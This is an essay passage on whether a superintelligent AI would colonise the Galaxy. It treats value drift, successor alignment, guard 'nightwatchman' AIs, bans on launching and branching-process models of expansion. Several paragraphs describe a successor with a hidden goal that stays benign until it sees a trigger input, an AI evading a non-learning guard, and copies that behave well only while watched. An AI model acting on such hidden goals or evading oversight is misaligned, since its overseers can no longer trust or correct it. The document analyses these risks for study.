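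The models in these experiments didn't learn permanently, because only the text in front of them changed. Other studies look at agents that train on their own experience. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that self-training could weaken a model's safety even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, and that a short round of safety training afterwards helped. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that this kind of decay was widespread in its tests and that current alignment methods gave limited protection. *SEABench* (2026) tests for the same problem in agents that are adapting only to become more capable, with no attacker involved.

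These results make it hard to assume that an agent will keep its goal just because its designers wrote it down. But they give almost no idea of the rate of goal drift to expect from a superintelligence. The trading experiments gave models released in 2025 or earlier a choice between only two goals, and nobody had designed those models to preserve a goal for a century, let alone a million years.

### Deliberate revision and successors

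An AI that wants paperclips has good reason to keep that goal, since it would probably make fewer paperclips if it wanted something else. An AI is more likely to revise its values deliberately if its goal requires it to work out what to value. One told to do whatever is right, for example, might keep changing its mind about what that is. According to Forethought's report, all institutions that take philosophy seriously might eventually reach similar conclusions. The colonies could then keep acting alike even after abandoning their original values. If they reached different conclusions, they could abandon those values and also stop acting alike.

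Upgrades are a more ordinary reason for values to change. A colony that builds a smarter successor has to make sure the successor has the same values, which is the alignment problem human developers face now. Suppose each colony replaces its AI once every million years, and one handover in 10,000 goes wrong. After a billion years and 1,000 handovers, nearly 10 per cent of colonies, or more than nine billion, would have changed their values.

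Careful testing would reduce the failure rate. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest making each successor only slightly more capable than its testers, and having many testers check each of its decisions. But they warn that a successor with a hidden goal could behave well until it received an input that no tester could produce but it could easily recognise, such as the factors of an extremely large number. To detect such a goal, the testers would need to read the successor's intentions directly from its internal workings, and nobody knows whether they could do so reliably.

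The original AI could avoid most handovers by improving itself as far as possible before launching any colonies, then forbidding them to improve themselves further. Spending 10,000 years on this would add about 0.2 per cent to the time needed to reach the far edge of the galaxy. But the AI couldn't be sure its design was the best possible, and a colony that found a better one, or faced a rival that had one, would have a strong reason to break the rule.

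### Takeover by a local rival

A colony could also keep its own values but lose its star system to another agent, such as an AI it built for some local job or a mutated probe. Astronomers have modelled mutated probes because mutation might explain why we see no probes. In 2005, Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some probes would start to prey on others and so keep their numbers down.

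In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) simulated predator and prey probes travelling between 500 stars. Prey copied themselves from raw material, and predators copied themselves by consuming prey. He modelled their numbers with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. The populations rose and fell over roughly nine million years and often settled into a balance. With his standard inputs, the equations balance at about 1,000 prey per star, a twentieth of what each star could support. Forgan rejected predators as an explanation for why we see no sign of aliens, because so many probes would remain. His simulation started with both kinds present, so it doesn't estimate how often predators would arise.

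Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, objected that a mutated probe could still mine asteroids as its ancestors did. With *x* original probes and *y* mutants, their model is:

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = Ay + δxy + Bx − γy

The original probes multiply at a rate α, die from predation at a rate set by β, and mutate at a rate B. The mutants gain from predation at a rate set by δ and die off at a rate γ. The new term, Ay, is the mutants' growth on raw material alone. If A is larger than γ, the mutants don't depend on their prey, and they drive the originals to extinction. The total number of probes still grows about as fast as it would have without mutation.

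Predatory mutants therefore make little difference to how far probes spread, but they are close to the worst case for preserving the original values, because the Galaxy fills up with machines that use the original probes as raw material. However, the model assumes that the mutants win each encounter. It also leaves out distance, which Wiley thinks is decisive. Mutants would arise behind the settlement front and travel no faster than it, so they could hardly catch the originals until the front reached the end of the Galaxy and had no new stars to settle.

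Chen and colleagues advise against using a kill code as a safeguard to disable any probe that has changed too much. Linking a probe's ability to recognise its own kind with its ability to feed might make a single mutation more likely to disrupt both and produce a predator that eats only the originals. The total population would then stop growing. Their advice suits a builder who wants as many probes as possible, but an AI that cares what its probes do might prefer a lineage that stalls to one that turns against it.

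A colony's AI would also have the advantage of arriving first. It could control all the industry around its star and monitor anything it built for signs of disloyalty. Sending a guardian AI with the probe would be a stronger form of the same precaution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution this dominant could stop any local rival, but they are less confident that it could resist hacking. Hacking is a particular danger for identical colonies, because a radio message that could take over one might take over all.

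### Empires, languages and scriptures

Human history seems to suggest that the copies' values would drift. Empires break up, Latin became French, Spanish and Romanian, and nearly every large religion has split. Forethought's report argues that states have mostly fallen for reasons that need not apply to an AI, such as invasion, ageing rulers, new technology and rebellion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because it lost a war, so its fall is very weak evidence about whether a unified civilisation without neighbours would drift. But removing one of these causes may not make a regime last much longer. The report cites a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

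Scripture is a better analogy than language for copying a superintelligence's values, because children learn a language from a limited sample of speech and nobody checks the result against a master copy. Jewish scribes came to count the letters and words of the Hebrew Bible, which helps detect copying errors, as a checksum does. A scroll of Isaiah found near the Dead Sea differs mostly in spelling and other small details from manuscripts about 1,000 years younger. Yet communities that share this text have disagreed deeply about what it requires of them.

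Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see the main advantage of storing a whole mind, rather than a text like the Bible, as being able to ask it how its values apply to a new technology. Consulting the mind should prevent many disagreements, although it would have to learn about the technology first, and different colonies might describe the technology differently.

### A billion years of 100 billion colonies

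Keeping every colony loyal is much harder than keeping a typical colony loyal, because there would be so many of them. If 100 billion colonies last for a billion years, they accumulate 10^20 colony-years. To expect fewer than one departure from the original values in that time, the AI would need a departure rate below 10^-20 per colony per year. At exactly that rate, the chance of at least one departure would be 63 per cent.

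| Chance of departure per colony per year | Share of colonies that depart in a billion years | Number of colonies |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 | 63% | 63 billion |
| 10^-12 | 0.1% | 100 million |
| 10^-15 | 0.0001% | 100,000 |
| 10^-20 | one in 100 billion | 1 |

At a rate of one in a trillion, 99.9 per cent of colonies would stay loyal, which would be a great success for most goals, but 100 million would not. An AI that could tolerate those exceptions could therefore manage with far less reliable colonies than one that couldn't tolerate any.

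The AI also could not confirm by testing alone that it had reached 10^-20. If it simulated a billion colonies at 1,000 times normal speed, it would need 100 million years to accumulate 10^20 colony-years. It would have to rely on a proof or a very good theory of how its own values worked, and the theory might be wrong.

The calculation assumes that colonies depart from the original values independently of one another, which is unlikely if they are identical. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that all 100 billion colonies share a flaw that will eventually change their values. The expected number of departures from this flaw is 100,000, but the actual number would be either zero or 100 billion. Variety among the colonies would protect against a shared flaw, but it would also give them more ways to disagree.

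The calculation also ignores neighbours that might restore a deviant colony's original values. With a departure rate of one in a billion per year, 63 per cent of colonies would eventually change if nobody intervened. If neighbours restored each one within 1,000 years, only about 100,000 would be deviant at any moment. A thousand years may be long enough, since a neighbour 10 light-years away could notice the change after ten years and have a probe there a century later. But the neighbour would have to win any fight that followed and correctly identify which colony had changed. Neighbouring colonies often share a recent ancestor, so if that ancestor's values had changed, they would probably all agree with one another and "correct" the one colony that had kept the original values.

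## Refusing to launch, or sending an enforcer with every probe

An AI at the Sun that had worked through those figures would expect some of its colonies to turn away from its goal, and a few of them might become dangerous. It could decide to found no colonies, or it could send an enforcer with each probe to keep the new colony working towards that goal.

### Hanson's case for a ban

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Robin Hanson argues that a strong central human government would be tempted to stay at home. He expects a strong world government over the coming centuries because organisations have grown in size and scope since people lived in small bands of foragers. It would regulate economic competition, population growth and changes in values, and independent colonies could undo that regulation. A colony's population might grow rapidly, its values might change, and its industries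 might outcompete those at home. Independent colonies would also lower the status of the central government's leaders.

The government could try to keep its colonies under tight control instead, but Hanson thinks this would be very hard. Colonists can't wait for distant approval of every decision, and they can't take part in government as equals without slowing it down enormously. A single group of descendants that breaks away and keeps expanding can also cancel out every success elsewhere. This danger grows with the number of colonies, the distance between them and the power of their technology, so the government might simply forbid settlement beyond some manageable limit. (Hanson also speculates that aliens behind some UFO sightings have enforced such a ban on themselves for millions of years, but his argument about future governments doesn't depend on this.)

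In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson asks what could still prevent humanity from becoming visible across the Galaxy. He sees four possible endpoints:

1. Expeditions leave the solar system fairly freely. Their descendants fill the Galaxy with many different cultures, and Earth may soon have to contest control of itself with some very strange and powerful ones.
2. A catastrophe is so severe that no new civilisation arises in the half billion years for which Earth can still support advanced life.
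3. Expeditions leave, but under such heavy and permanent constraints that they can neither threaten Earth nor develop into a galaxy of independent cultures.
4. A world government entrenches itself on Earth and stops every expedition from leaving.

Hanson considers the entrenched government the biggest obstacle. He thinks a large enough catastrophe is hard to bring about, because life should recover from even quite large disasters, and he calls permanent constraints on colonies "crazy hard". A permanent ban mostly requires that world culture keep merging and governments keep becoming more capable and more centralised. He expects this to happen even if one civilisation falls and another replaces it, or if human-level AIs come to dominate society. Once there was nothing left to invent, the government wouldn't need to be flexible, only to keep its abilities and its control of Earth.

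Only part of this carries over to a superintelligence that already controls the solar system. Such an AI has no status to protect and may have no subjects whose competition it needs to regulate. But it has at least as much reason as a human government to fear drifting values, and a runaway colony would be just as hard to call back.

### What a permanent ban would take

A ban fails for good the first time a self-replicating probe escapes and finds a usable star. For the ban to have even odds of lasting a billion years, the chance of an escape would have to be no more than about one in 1.4 billion per year.

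No human government could plausibly manage this. A commenter on Hanson's post about the four endpoints doubted that any way of staying at home could hold for half a billion years, since there would be many more attempts to expand. If each world government lasted 10,000 years and passed the ban to its successor with 99.9 per cent reliability, the ban would have about a 2 in 10^22 chance of surviving the 50,000 governments needed to span that time. Another commenter pointed out that people escape even from North Korea.

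In *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government*, a conversation posted on the forum LessWrong, one speaker wants no colonies until a world government can manage them, then concedes that only a world government could enforce the delay. The other thinks large organisations stay competent only while they have rivals, so a government without any would decay until it could not survive two crises at once. A commenter replied that a single AI could do a great deal of error correction on itself and would be far more powerful than anything around it.

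That reply seems right. An AI that remains one agent never has to pass the ban to a successor government, and it can inspect all its parts within hours because they are in one solar system. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant institution could keep its values for millions of years, and their argument applies more easily to one site than to 100 billion. To expect fewer than one failure in a billion years, the AI needs a yearly failure rate below 10^-9 if it stays home, or below 10^-20 per colony if it settles the whole Galaxy.

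Even so, the AI would have to watch launches very closely. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found that ships no faster than Voyager could spread across the Galaxy within a few hundred million years, and people have already sent several spacecraft out of the solar system at roughly that speed. If a replicator can weigh as little as 30 grams, the AI would have to notice an object that small leaving on an ordinary rocket. The probe would take about 75,000 years to reach the nearest star, so the AI would have plenty of time to catch it if it knew the probe existed.

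The AI might therefore want guards at nearby stars to deal with any probe it missed. But a guard able to stop a new colony would need its own industry, which would make it a colony too. In a post that Arjun Panickssery collects in *Our Future*, Hanson imagines rare civilisations that expand quietly, mainly to keep the universe natural and stop grabby civilisations from arising. Such a civilisation forgoes most of the benefit of expansion and still has to keep its outposts loyal.

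A ban also leaves the rest of the Galaxy to any rival. In Hanson's model, grabby civilisations appear about once per million galaxies, spread at roughly half the speed of light and would reach us in about a billion years. These figures are very uncertain, but an AI that stayed at one star would be almost helpless against a civilisation holding thousands of galaxies. Its best hope might be the newcomers' curiosity. Hanson thinks they would devote considerable resources to studying the few other civilisations they found, and might preserve a living one for that purpose.

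Hanson doubts that a danger a billion years away would matter much next to more immediate concerns, and he is clearly right about an impatient AI. Discounting the future by only a millionth of one per cent a year would reduce the danger to less than a ten-thousandth of its full weight. An AI that did not discount the future at all would have to take the danger seriously, and it might also reason that a rival could be much closer than the model suggests.

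A ban is also less likely because an AI that could hold itself to one policy for a billion years would have solved most of the problem of keeping a colony loyal, so it would have less reason to fear colonies. A ban makes most sense for an AI that trusts itself while it can check its own parts, but doesn't trust copies it can't check. Such an AI is easy to imagine, but it is a narrower case than Hanson's argument about governments suggests.

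### Moving as one civilisation

Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, considers what a civilisation should do if it must eventually leave its star. Settlers in another system would be cut off by the communication delay, would have no obligation to stay in touch, and could drift in ideology and technology. After a few million years, they might return as conquerors. Erasing every memory of home during the voyage wouldn't remove the danger, because the settlers might still find the old system eventually. Harry adds that the risk grows with time and each time the civilisation splits again.

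Harry argues that fragmentation is a greater risk than astronomical disasters, because a civilisation can predict those disasters but can't predict how other civilisations will develop. He is answering the usual argument for spreading out, which is that no single disaster could then destroy everyone. A civilisation that chose to migrate would therefore have a reason to move everyone at once. He estimates that moving ten billion people at a tenth of light speed would take about 10^31 joules, which the Sun emits in about seven hours.

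An AI could move more easily than ten billion people because it doesn't need farms or gravity. But it would gain very little by moving. Harry expects a young star like the Sun to last a migrating civilisation about ten billion years, so the civilisation would use only a handful of stars and leave the rest of the Galaxy empty. If a superintelligence only migrated, the prediction that it would fill the Galaxy would fail, just as it would under a ban.

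Harry gives the idea only one paragraph, in a paper that prefers staying put and engineering the solar system to keep Earth habitable. His comparison of risks also assumes that nobody can foresee how settlers will develop. If an AI's colonies were much more predictable than human ones, having many homes could again be the safer choice.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

The political scientist Daniel Deudney has argued that human expansion into space carries unacceptable risks of interplanetary war and totalitarian government. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, replies that better institutions could reduce these risks, starting with a stronger United Nations or a World Space Agency and leading towards a federation of planets. A federation could hear of a violation within the solar system in hours, but any help it sent to another star would arrive far too late, so the enforcer would have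 to be there already.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. A supplement on governing space mentions in passing that every probe sent to another star could carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop the colony from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this into a proposal. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people.

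If many different societies settle space, the proposal would let each govern itself but forbid all of them to seize others' property, destroy the universe or create suffering on an astronomical scale.

Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a nightwatchman. Designing it and agreeing on its rules might delay the first launch, perhaps until technology is nearly mature and people know which dangers the nightwatchman must guard against. Forethought would exempt probes that can't replicate or that travel very slowly, since these couldn't win a race for territory. Exempting slow probes is safe only if guarded colonies reach the stars before them, because a slow replicator can still fill an empty galaxy.

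The nightwatchman stays in charge by keeping an overwhelming advantage over everyone else in the colony. It watches industry as it grows and monitors the creation of any new superintelligence, which must either share the nightwatchman's aims or be unable to interfere with it. In the running case, it would start with a great advantage because the colony would consist of only the probe when it landed, so the nightwatchman could control the first factory and everything built afterwards.

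No probe may leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman. Each daughter colony applies the same rule to its own probes, so the original AI doesn't have to supervise any of them. The nightwatchman also blocks launches that break rules against racing, which are meant to stop colonies from burning up resources to reach unclaimed stars first.

**How the rules change.** The nightwatchmen accept updates from legitimate authorities. An update might add a prohibition that everyone has voted for, or warn of a danger that somebody has discovered. A referendum of the whole Galaxy, run from the Sun, would take 225,000 years, because the proposal would have to go out, the votes come back and the result go out again. Warnings would be slow too, so if a colony discovered a new danger, its nightwatchman would have to recognise it unaided. Forethought expects such warnings to be mostly unnecessary,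 because people would have learned most of the relevant physics before leaving the solar system.

The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between systems. A distant partner could otherwise cheat until news of the cheating arrived, and observers far away might be unable to tell what its computers were running. The proposal even allows for a nightwatchman that collects taxes to fund public goods.

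An AI with no human settlers could adapt this design by dividing each colony into two parts. One would learn, build and pursue the AI's goal, and the other, a guard, would enforce a few fixed prohibitions. A narrow rule such as "let no probe leave without a copy of yourself" should be easier to preserve than a goal such as "protect people", because it leaves less to interpret. However, if the colony lost interest in making paperclips, the guard would stop it from attacking its neighbours but wouldn't make it resume production.

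Guarding an AI that keeps learning is also much harder than guarding a border. If the guard never learned, the AI might eventually think of an evasion the guard couldn't recognise, but if the guard learned as freely as the AI, its own understanding of the rules might change. The proposal tries to avoid this problem by preventing anyone in the colony from becoming a threat, which could be a serious restriction for an AI that wanted its colonies to invent things.

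### The proposal's weaknesses

Forethought describes several drawbacks of its own proposal. One is lock-in, where values or institutions become fixed for an extremely long time. A code that forbade too much and was too hard to update could end moral and social progress. If it forbade too little or was too easy to change, rogue actors would get round it or rewrite it. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* gives an example of a rule that might be bad to lock in. It objects that the scenario it criticises would turn the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI into permanent property rights over the cosmos, with some people buying up other people's galaxies.

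Surveillance is another drawback. A nightwatchman would have to detect attempts to build superweapons, launch spacecraft or weaken its own powers, which might mean monitoring every large industrial facility around every star. Forethought accepts that this conflicts with some ideas of freedom and privacy, and says it would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code. It also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once all reachable stars had been settled and the galaxies had drifted out of contact, but nothing would then prevent extreme suffering within each galaxy.

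An AI that governed only copies of itself might not mind the surveillance, but it would still worry about a flaw in the nightwatchmen. They would hold unchallengeable power at every star, so if they were identical, a single bug could turn them against the AI across the whole Galaxy at once. Using different designs would reduce that risk but raise the chance that at least one was faulty.

Suppose that each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw, independent of the others.

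| Arrangement | Chance that at least some colonies lose their protection | Chance that all of them do |
|---|---|---|
| One design everywhere | 1% | 1% |
| Ten designs, each guarding a tenth of the colonies | 9.6% | 1 in 10^20 |
| Three designs at every colony, deciding by majority | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Whether one design or ten is better depends on what an unguarded colony can do. If it can only waste its own star, ten are much better, because they make losing everything almost impossible. If a single unguarded colony could destroy all the others, one design is better. Putting three designs at every colony appears to avoid most of the trade-off, but this relies heavily on their flaws being independent. Separately written programs often fail on the same difficult inputs, and three guards designed by one superintelligence might share its blind spots.

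Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be well below one. Keeping it to 0.01 for 100 billion colonies over a billion years would require a failure rate of 10^-22 per colony per year. If each of the four billion galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg thought the fastest probes could reach had that many colonies, the rate would have to be a few times 10^-32. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software (programs with a mathematical proof that they meet their specification) might make this possible. But a proof helps only if the specification is right, and nobody has yet written a precise specification of "don't create astronomical suffering".

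Forethought also warns against launching first and sending nightwatchmen later, because rogue systems might outrun or overpower them. In the running case, the settlement front would find it difficult to outrun them because it stops for 500 years at every hop. Nightwatchmen that left 6,000 years late and flew straight outwards at the same speed would catch it 1,200 years after leaving. But by then the front would enclose about 17,000 stars, many with colonies that had thousands of years of industry and did not want to be guarded. A rogue colony could also stay ahead of equally fast nightwatchmen by sending its probes on long direct flights.

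### Is it "crazy hard"?

Hanson's low opinion of constrained expansion partly reflects the difficulty of ruling from far away. The nightwatchman avoids this difficulty because it needs no approval from Earth. One reader of *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* imagined a governor and a garrison in every system and asked why they would obey a distant authority when relief would take generations to arrive. Human governors might well disobey, but a nightwatchman that wanted to enforce its code for its own sake wouldn't need a distant authority to make it do so.

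But Hanson's objection that one lasting failure could undo all the successes still applies, because local enforcement makes failures rarer without limiting their consequences. He is probably right that nobody could justifiably be confident of constraining 100 billion colonies for a billion years without a single exception. His argument is weaker if the AI can tolerate some exceptions. Keeping 99.9 per cent of colonies constrained would be an enormous engineering achievement, but he doesn't show that a superintelligence couldn't manage it.

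### When each choice pays

The decision depends mainly on three quantities. Let p be the chance that a colony stays loyal, V the value of a loyal colony to the AI at the Sun, and H the harm that a disloyal one would do to the AI's goal. Refusing to launch gains and loses nothing. An unguarded colony is worth, on average,

pV − (1 − p)H

so it is worth founding if H/V is less than p/(1 − p). If 90 per cent of colonies stay loyal, the AI should launch unless a disloyal colony does more than nine times as much harm as a loyal one does good. At 99.9 per cent, it should launch unless the harm is more than 999 times as great.

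Suppose a nightwatchman raises the chance of loyalty from 90 to 99.9 per cent, but its monitoring and restrictions reduce the colony's value by a fifth. In the table, V is 1.

| Harm from a disloyal colony (H) | Unguarded colony | Colony with a nightwatchman | No colony | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | Launch unguarded |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | Almost a tie |
| 10 | −0.10 | 0.79 | 0 | Send a nightwatchman |
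| 100 | −9.10 | 0.70 | 0 | Send a nightwatchman |
| 1,000 | −99.10 | −0.20 | 0 | Stay at home |

With these inputs, sending a nightwatchman is best when the harm from a disloyal colony is between about 1 and 800 times the value of a loyal one. The range would be similar if the nightwatchman left loyalty at 90 per cent but made disloyal colonies only a hundredth as harmful. The exact limits depend on invented figures, but a nightwatchman is generally worth sending when the harm is moderate. It isn't worth the trouble if a disloyal colony merely wastes its own star, and if the harm is vast, launching is too risky even with a very good nightwatchman.

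The harm a colony does could fall anywhere in the table. A colony that lost interest in the AI's goal and kept to itself would do almost none. One that attacked its neighbours would do more, though how much depends on whether space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than taking it. The most extreme dangers threaten a whole galactic civilisation, and *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* catalogues them. The most discussed is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at light speed and destroy all matter it reached. Forethought reports Damon Binder's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that somebody with mature technology could trigger it deliberately.

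Whether a danger that large justifies a total ban depends on what the AI wants. Suppose that each colony has a 0.1 per cent chance of ever becoming disloyal, and that any disloyal colony would destroy everything, including the AI at home. The three goals from the earlier comparison of stars then lead to very different choices.

| Goal | Loyalty needed to justify a first colony | Best number of colonies at 99.9% loyalty | Chance of losing everything with that many |
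|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | about 1,000 | 63% |
| Logarithmic | 63% | about 190 | 17% |
| Bounded | 99% | 1 | 0.1% |

Each of these AIs would found at least one colony, but none would fill the Galaxy. The linear AI would settle about 1,000 stars and accept a 63 per cent chance of ruin, because the gamble is worth 368 times as much to it as its home star alone. The bounded AI would found one colony as a backup and then stop. If each colony had only a 90 per cent chance of staying loyal, the bounded AI would refuse to launch, while the linear AI would still found eight or nine colonies.

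This resembles Hanson's suggestion of a ban beyond some manageable limit more than a total ban. The nearest 1,000 stars lie within about 47 light-years of the Sun, and the AI in the running case could veto a colony's first launch up to 250 light-years away. But it would need something very like a nightwatchman to make sure that none of its colonies ever launched probes of their own.

The AI might learn a lot about p before launching anything. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *A nightwatchman on every probe*, a reader proposed increasing everyone's resources tenfold at a time within the solar system and studying what went wrong after each step. The AI could similarly give copies of itself control of separate moons, cut off their communications and watch whether the nightwatchmen kept them obedient. Such trials would probably expose crude failures, but they would be much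 less useful for detecting a colony that behaved well because it knew the AI was nearby, or one that took a million years to change its mind.

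## Whether a divided expansion would keep going

The expansion could continue even if the AI sent no nightwatchmen, or they failed, and its colonies diverged until none of them obeyed it. Olson's *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* describes an expansion across galaxies as "robust against mutations" if each colony has its own reason to expand further, and the same applies to expansion across stars. In the running example, one colony might launch probes to make more paperclips, its daughter to have a backup, and its granddaughter because it distrusts its neighbours. The settlement front would move just as fast as if all three still obeyed the original AI.

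Drift would therefore stop the expansion only if too few colonies had any reason to launch, or too few succeeded when they tried.

### More than one lasting colony each

The expansion will die out if each colony founds, on average, fewer than one colony that survives long enough to build up its industry and decide whether to launch missions of its own. The same mathematics describes how family names go extinct.

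Let m be the average number of lasting colonies that a colony founds, and suppose that the actual number varies at random around m (in a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent rare events). A colony's line dies out only if the line of every one of its daughters does. The chance s that the line lasts forever therefore satisfies

s = 1 − e^(−ms)

If m is 1 or less, the only solution is s = 0, so the line always dies out. When m is 0.9, it does so after an average of ten colonies, including the first. The line persists in about 31 per cent of cases when m is 1.2, and in about 80 per cent when m is 2.

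Nearly all the risk of dying out by chance comes early, while there are few colonies. If each colony founds an average of 1.2 new colonies, one colony's line has a 69 per cent chance of dying out, but the chance that ten independent lines all die out is only 2.3 per cent. For 100 lines, it is about 5 in 10^17. Once the expansion has reached a few hundred stars, bad luck alone is extremely unlikely to stop it, and something would have to push the average below one almost everywhere.

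The average number of lasting colonies founded per colony, m, depends on how many colonies are willing to launch probes and how many lasting colonies each of those founds. If half of all colonies refuse and the rest found four each, m is 2. If willing colonies found 100 each, the expansion can continue even if 98 per cent of colonies refuse. But this model assumes that every probe can find an empty star. If probes have a range of 10 light-years, a colony near the Sun can reach only about ten stars, and its neighbours may already have taken most of them.

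### Colonies that refuse to launch

In *The Fermi Paradox*, Landis (1998) allowed for this crowding with percolation theory, the mathematics of how a fluid seeps through porous rock. In his model, the stars form a cubic lattice and the expansion starts from one of them. Each new colony has a probability P of being willing to expand, in which case it settles its empty neighbours. Otherwise it never launches anything.

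Wiley explains that the outcome depends on whether P is above a critical value. Below it, the expansion always ends inside a shell of unwilling colonies. Above it, the expansion can grow indefinitely, but leaves gaps where unwilling colonies surround a group of empty stars. For a simple cubic lattice, where each star has six neighbours, the critical value is about 31 per cent. The branching model would put it at 20 per cent, because each colony has five neighbours besides its parent and must found more than one willing colony on average. The lattice's critical value is higher because several colonies often compete for the same star.

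The result depends heavily on how many stars each colony can reach. According to *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (2014), Hair and Hedman also let colonies settle stars diagonally across the lattice, which gives each star up to 26 neighbours. This lowers the critical value to about 10 per cent. *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (Centauri Dreams, 2012) quotes their finding that most large gaps eventually filled in. The largest gap in several simulations of 250,000 years was roughly 30 light-years across.

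*Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) objects that a real colony would send out more than five probes, and that colonies in contact with one another would notice unexplored regions and send more probes there. It proposes a range of 100 light-years, which would include nearly 10,000 stars near the Sun. The Carroll-Nellenback team's threshold for expansion to continue is about four suitable neighbours within range. If an unwilling colony blocks the front as an unsuitable star would, about 40 per cent of colonies must be willing at a range of 10 light-years, but only one in 2,500 at 100 light-years.

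Gaps are also unlikely to last. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues point out that models with motionless stars can't show that empty regions would persist, because real stars move and carry their colonies with them. A star moving at 30 kilometres per second relative to its neighbours covers 30 light-years in 300,000 years, so a shell of unwilling colonies would soon break up. Landis's model also assumes that colonies never change their minds. Value drift could make an unwilling colony willing, so it is a poor reason to expect permanent gaps. A colony with a one-in-a-million chance of changing each year would probably change within 700,000 years.

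A collective loss of interest would be more serious. If one AI's colonies were faithful copies, an argument that convinced one to stop launching might convince them all, and in the running case a radio message containing it would travel 60 times as fast as the front. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues repeat Hart's objection that explanations of this kind rest on what they call the "monocultural fallacy", but the colonies of one AI might be a monoculture. The more the colonies had diverged, the less likely they would be to all lose interest, so a divided expansion might be harder to stop than a united one.

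### Colonies that die

Colonies that are willing to expand may still die out. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues assume that each colony lasts a limited time, so the founding of new colonies eventually balances the loss of old ones. They find that the Galaxy stays only partly settled under a range of conditions. Where suitable worlds happen to be concentrated, clusters of colonies can also last a long time within large empty regions.

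A simpler model, which ecologists use for animals living in scattered patches of habitat, gives a rough estimate of the share of stars that would stay settled. Suppose a colony would found m lasting colonies during its lifetime if every star it tried were empty. If a share X of stars is already settled, it founds only m(1 − X). The number of colonies is steady when each founds one lasting colony in its lifetime, which happens when X = 1 − 1/m.

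| Lasting colonies founded when all targets are empty (m) | Chance that one colony's line persists | Share of usable stars settled in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.05 | 9% | 5% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 90% |

This model lets a colony reach any star in the Galaxy. Real colonies would compete for the same nearby stars, so the true shares would probably be lower and the colonies more clustered.

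The Galaxy could stay half-settled while expansion continues, with new colonies replacing abandoned ones. If colonies last a million years and half the usable stars are settled at any time, a typical star will be settled and abandoned hundreds of times in a billion years. A colony run by an AI might last much longer than a million years, because the AI wouldn't age and could replace worn machinery.

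Sebastian (2026), in *Against Grabby Expansion*, makes the much stronger claim that expansionist civilisations burn out altogether. The paper is a self-published preprint that has not been through peer review. In its simulation, a civilisation's resources R change according to

dR/dt = gR(1 − R/K) − αeRL²/τ − ξR(1 − γc)

Resources grow at a rate g towards a ceiling K. The civilisation spends a share e of its surplus on expansion, and L is the distance it has reached. The last term represents random shocks ξ, which do less damage if the civilisation invests a larger share c at home. The remaining symbols are constants. Strongly expansionist civilisations lasted an average of 204 million years, compared with 923 million for those that stayed compact.

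Sebastian then let civilisations split. The parent kept half its reach, while the daughter started again at L = 0 with half the resources. With splitting, a population of expansionists died out after 1.2 to 1.4 billion years instead of about 550 million.

This result comes from the L² term. A civilisation that reaches ten times as far loses a hundred times as large a share of its resources each year, and the equation includes no benefit from the extra distance. Sebastian takes the term from work on the thermodynamics of computing and uses it to represent the resources used in coordinating over a distance. But a divided expansion no longer coordinates over long distances. In the running case, a colony deals with stars about 10 light-years away, however far its ancestors have travelled, so its L and the share of resources it loses would stay roughly constant.

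Sebastian acknowledges that light-speed delay limits coordination but not uncoordinated replication, that the simulation's cost figures are assumed rather than measured, and that colonies might avoid the simulated outcome by sharing infrastructure. Even on the simulation's figures, the expansionists last 45 times as long as the running case needs to reach the far edge of the Galaxy. The result is therefore very weak evidence that a divided expansion would fail.

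### Why later settlers resemble launchers

Only colonies that launch have daughters, so all of a new colony's ancestors were launchers. Suppose that only 1 per cent of the AI's first colonies are willing to launch, and that each daughter has a 90 per cent chance of sharing its parent's attitude. Then 90 per cent of the colonies in every later generation will be willing. In Landis's model, a colony's willingness doesn't depend on its parent's, so the model leaves this effect out.

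Speed has a similar effect. Suppose two lineages start near the Sun, and one spends 500 years on industry before each launch while the other spends 250. The second lineage's front moves about 1.7 times as fast. Once both are spreading sideways through the disc, the faster lineage holds about 66 per cent of the stars settled so far, because the slower one hasn't reached them. Only the faster lineage settles the far edge. This would happen even if the original AI and most of its early colonies preferred to take their time.

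Selection of this kind requires differences that daughter probes inherit, and enough generations for those differences to matter. If every probe flew directly from the Sun, there would be one generation and no selection. The differences would come from the copying errors that worried the original AI. If an AI copied its probes so well that their values never changed, there would be no selection even after 7,500 generations, because no lineage would be faster than another.

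### Hanson's race for empty stars

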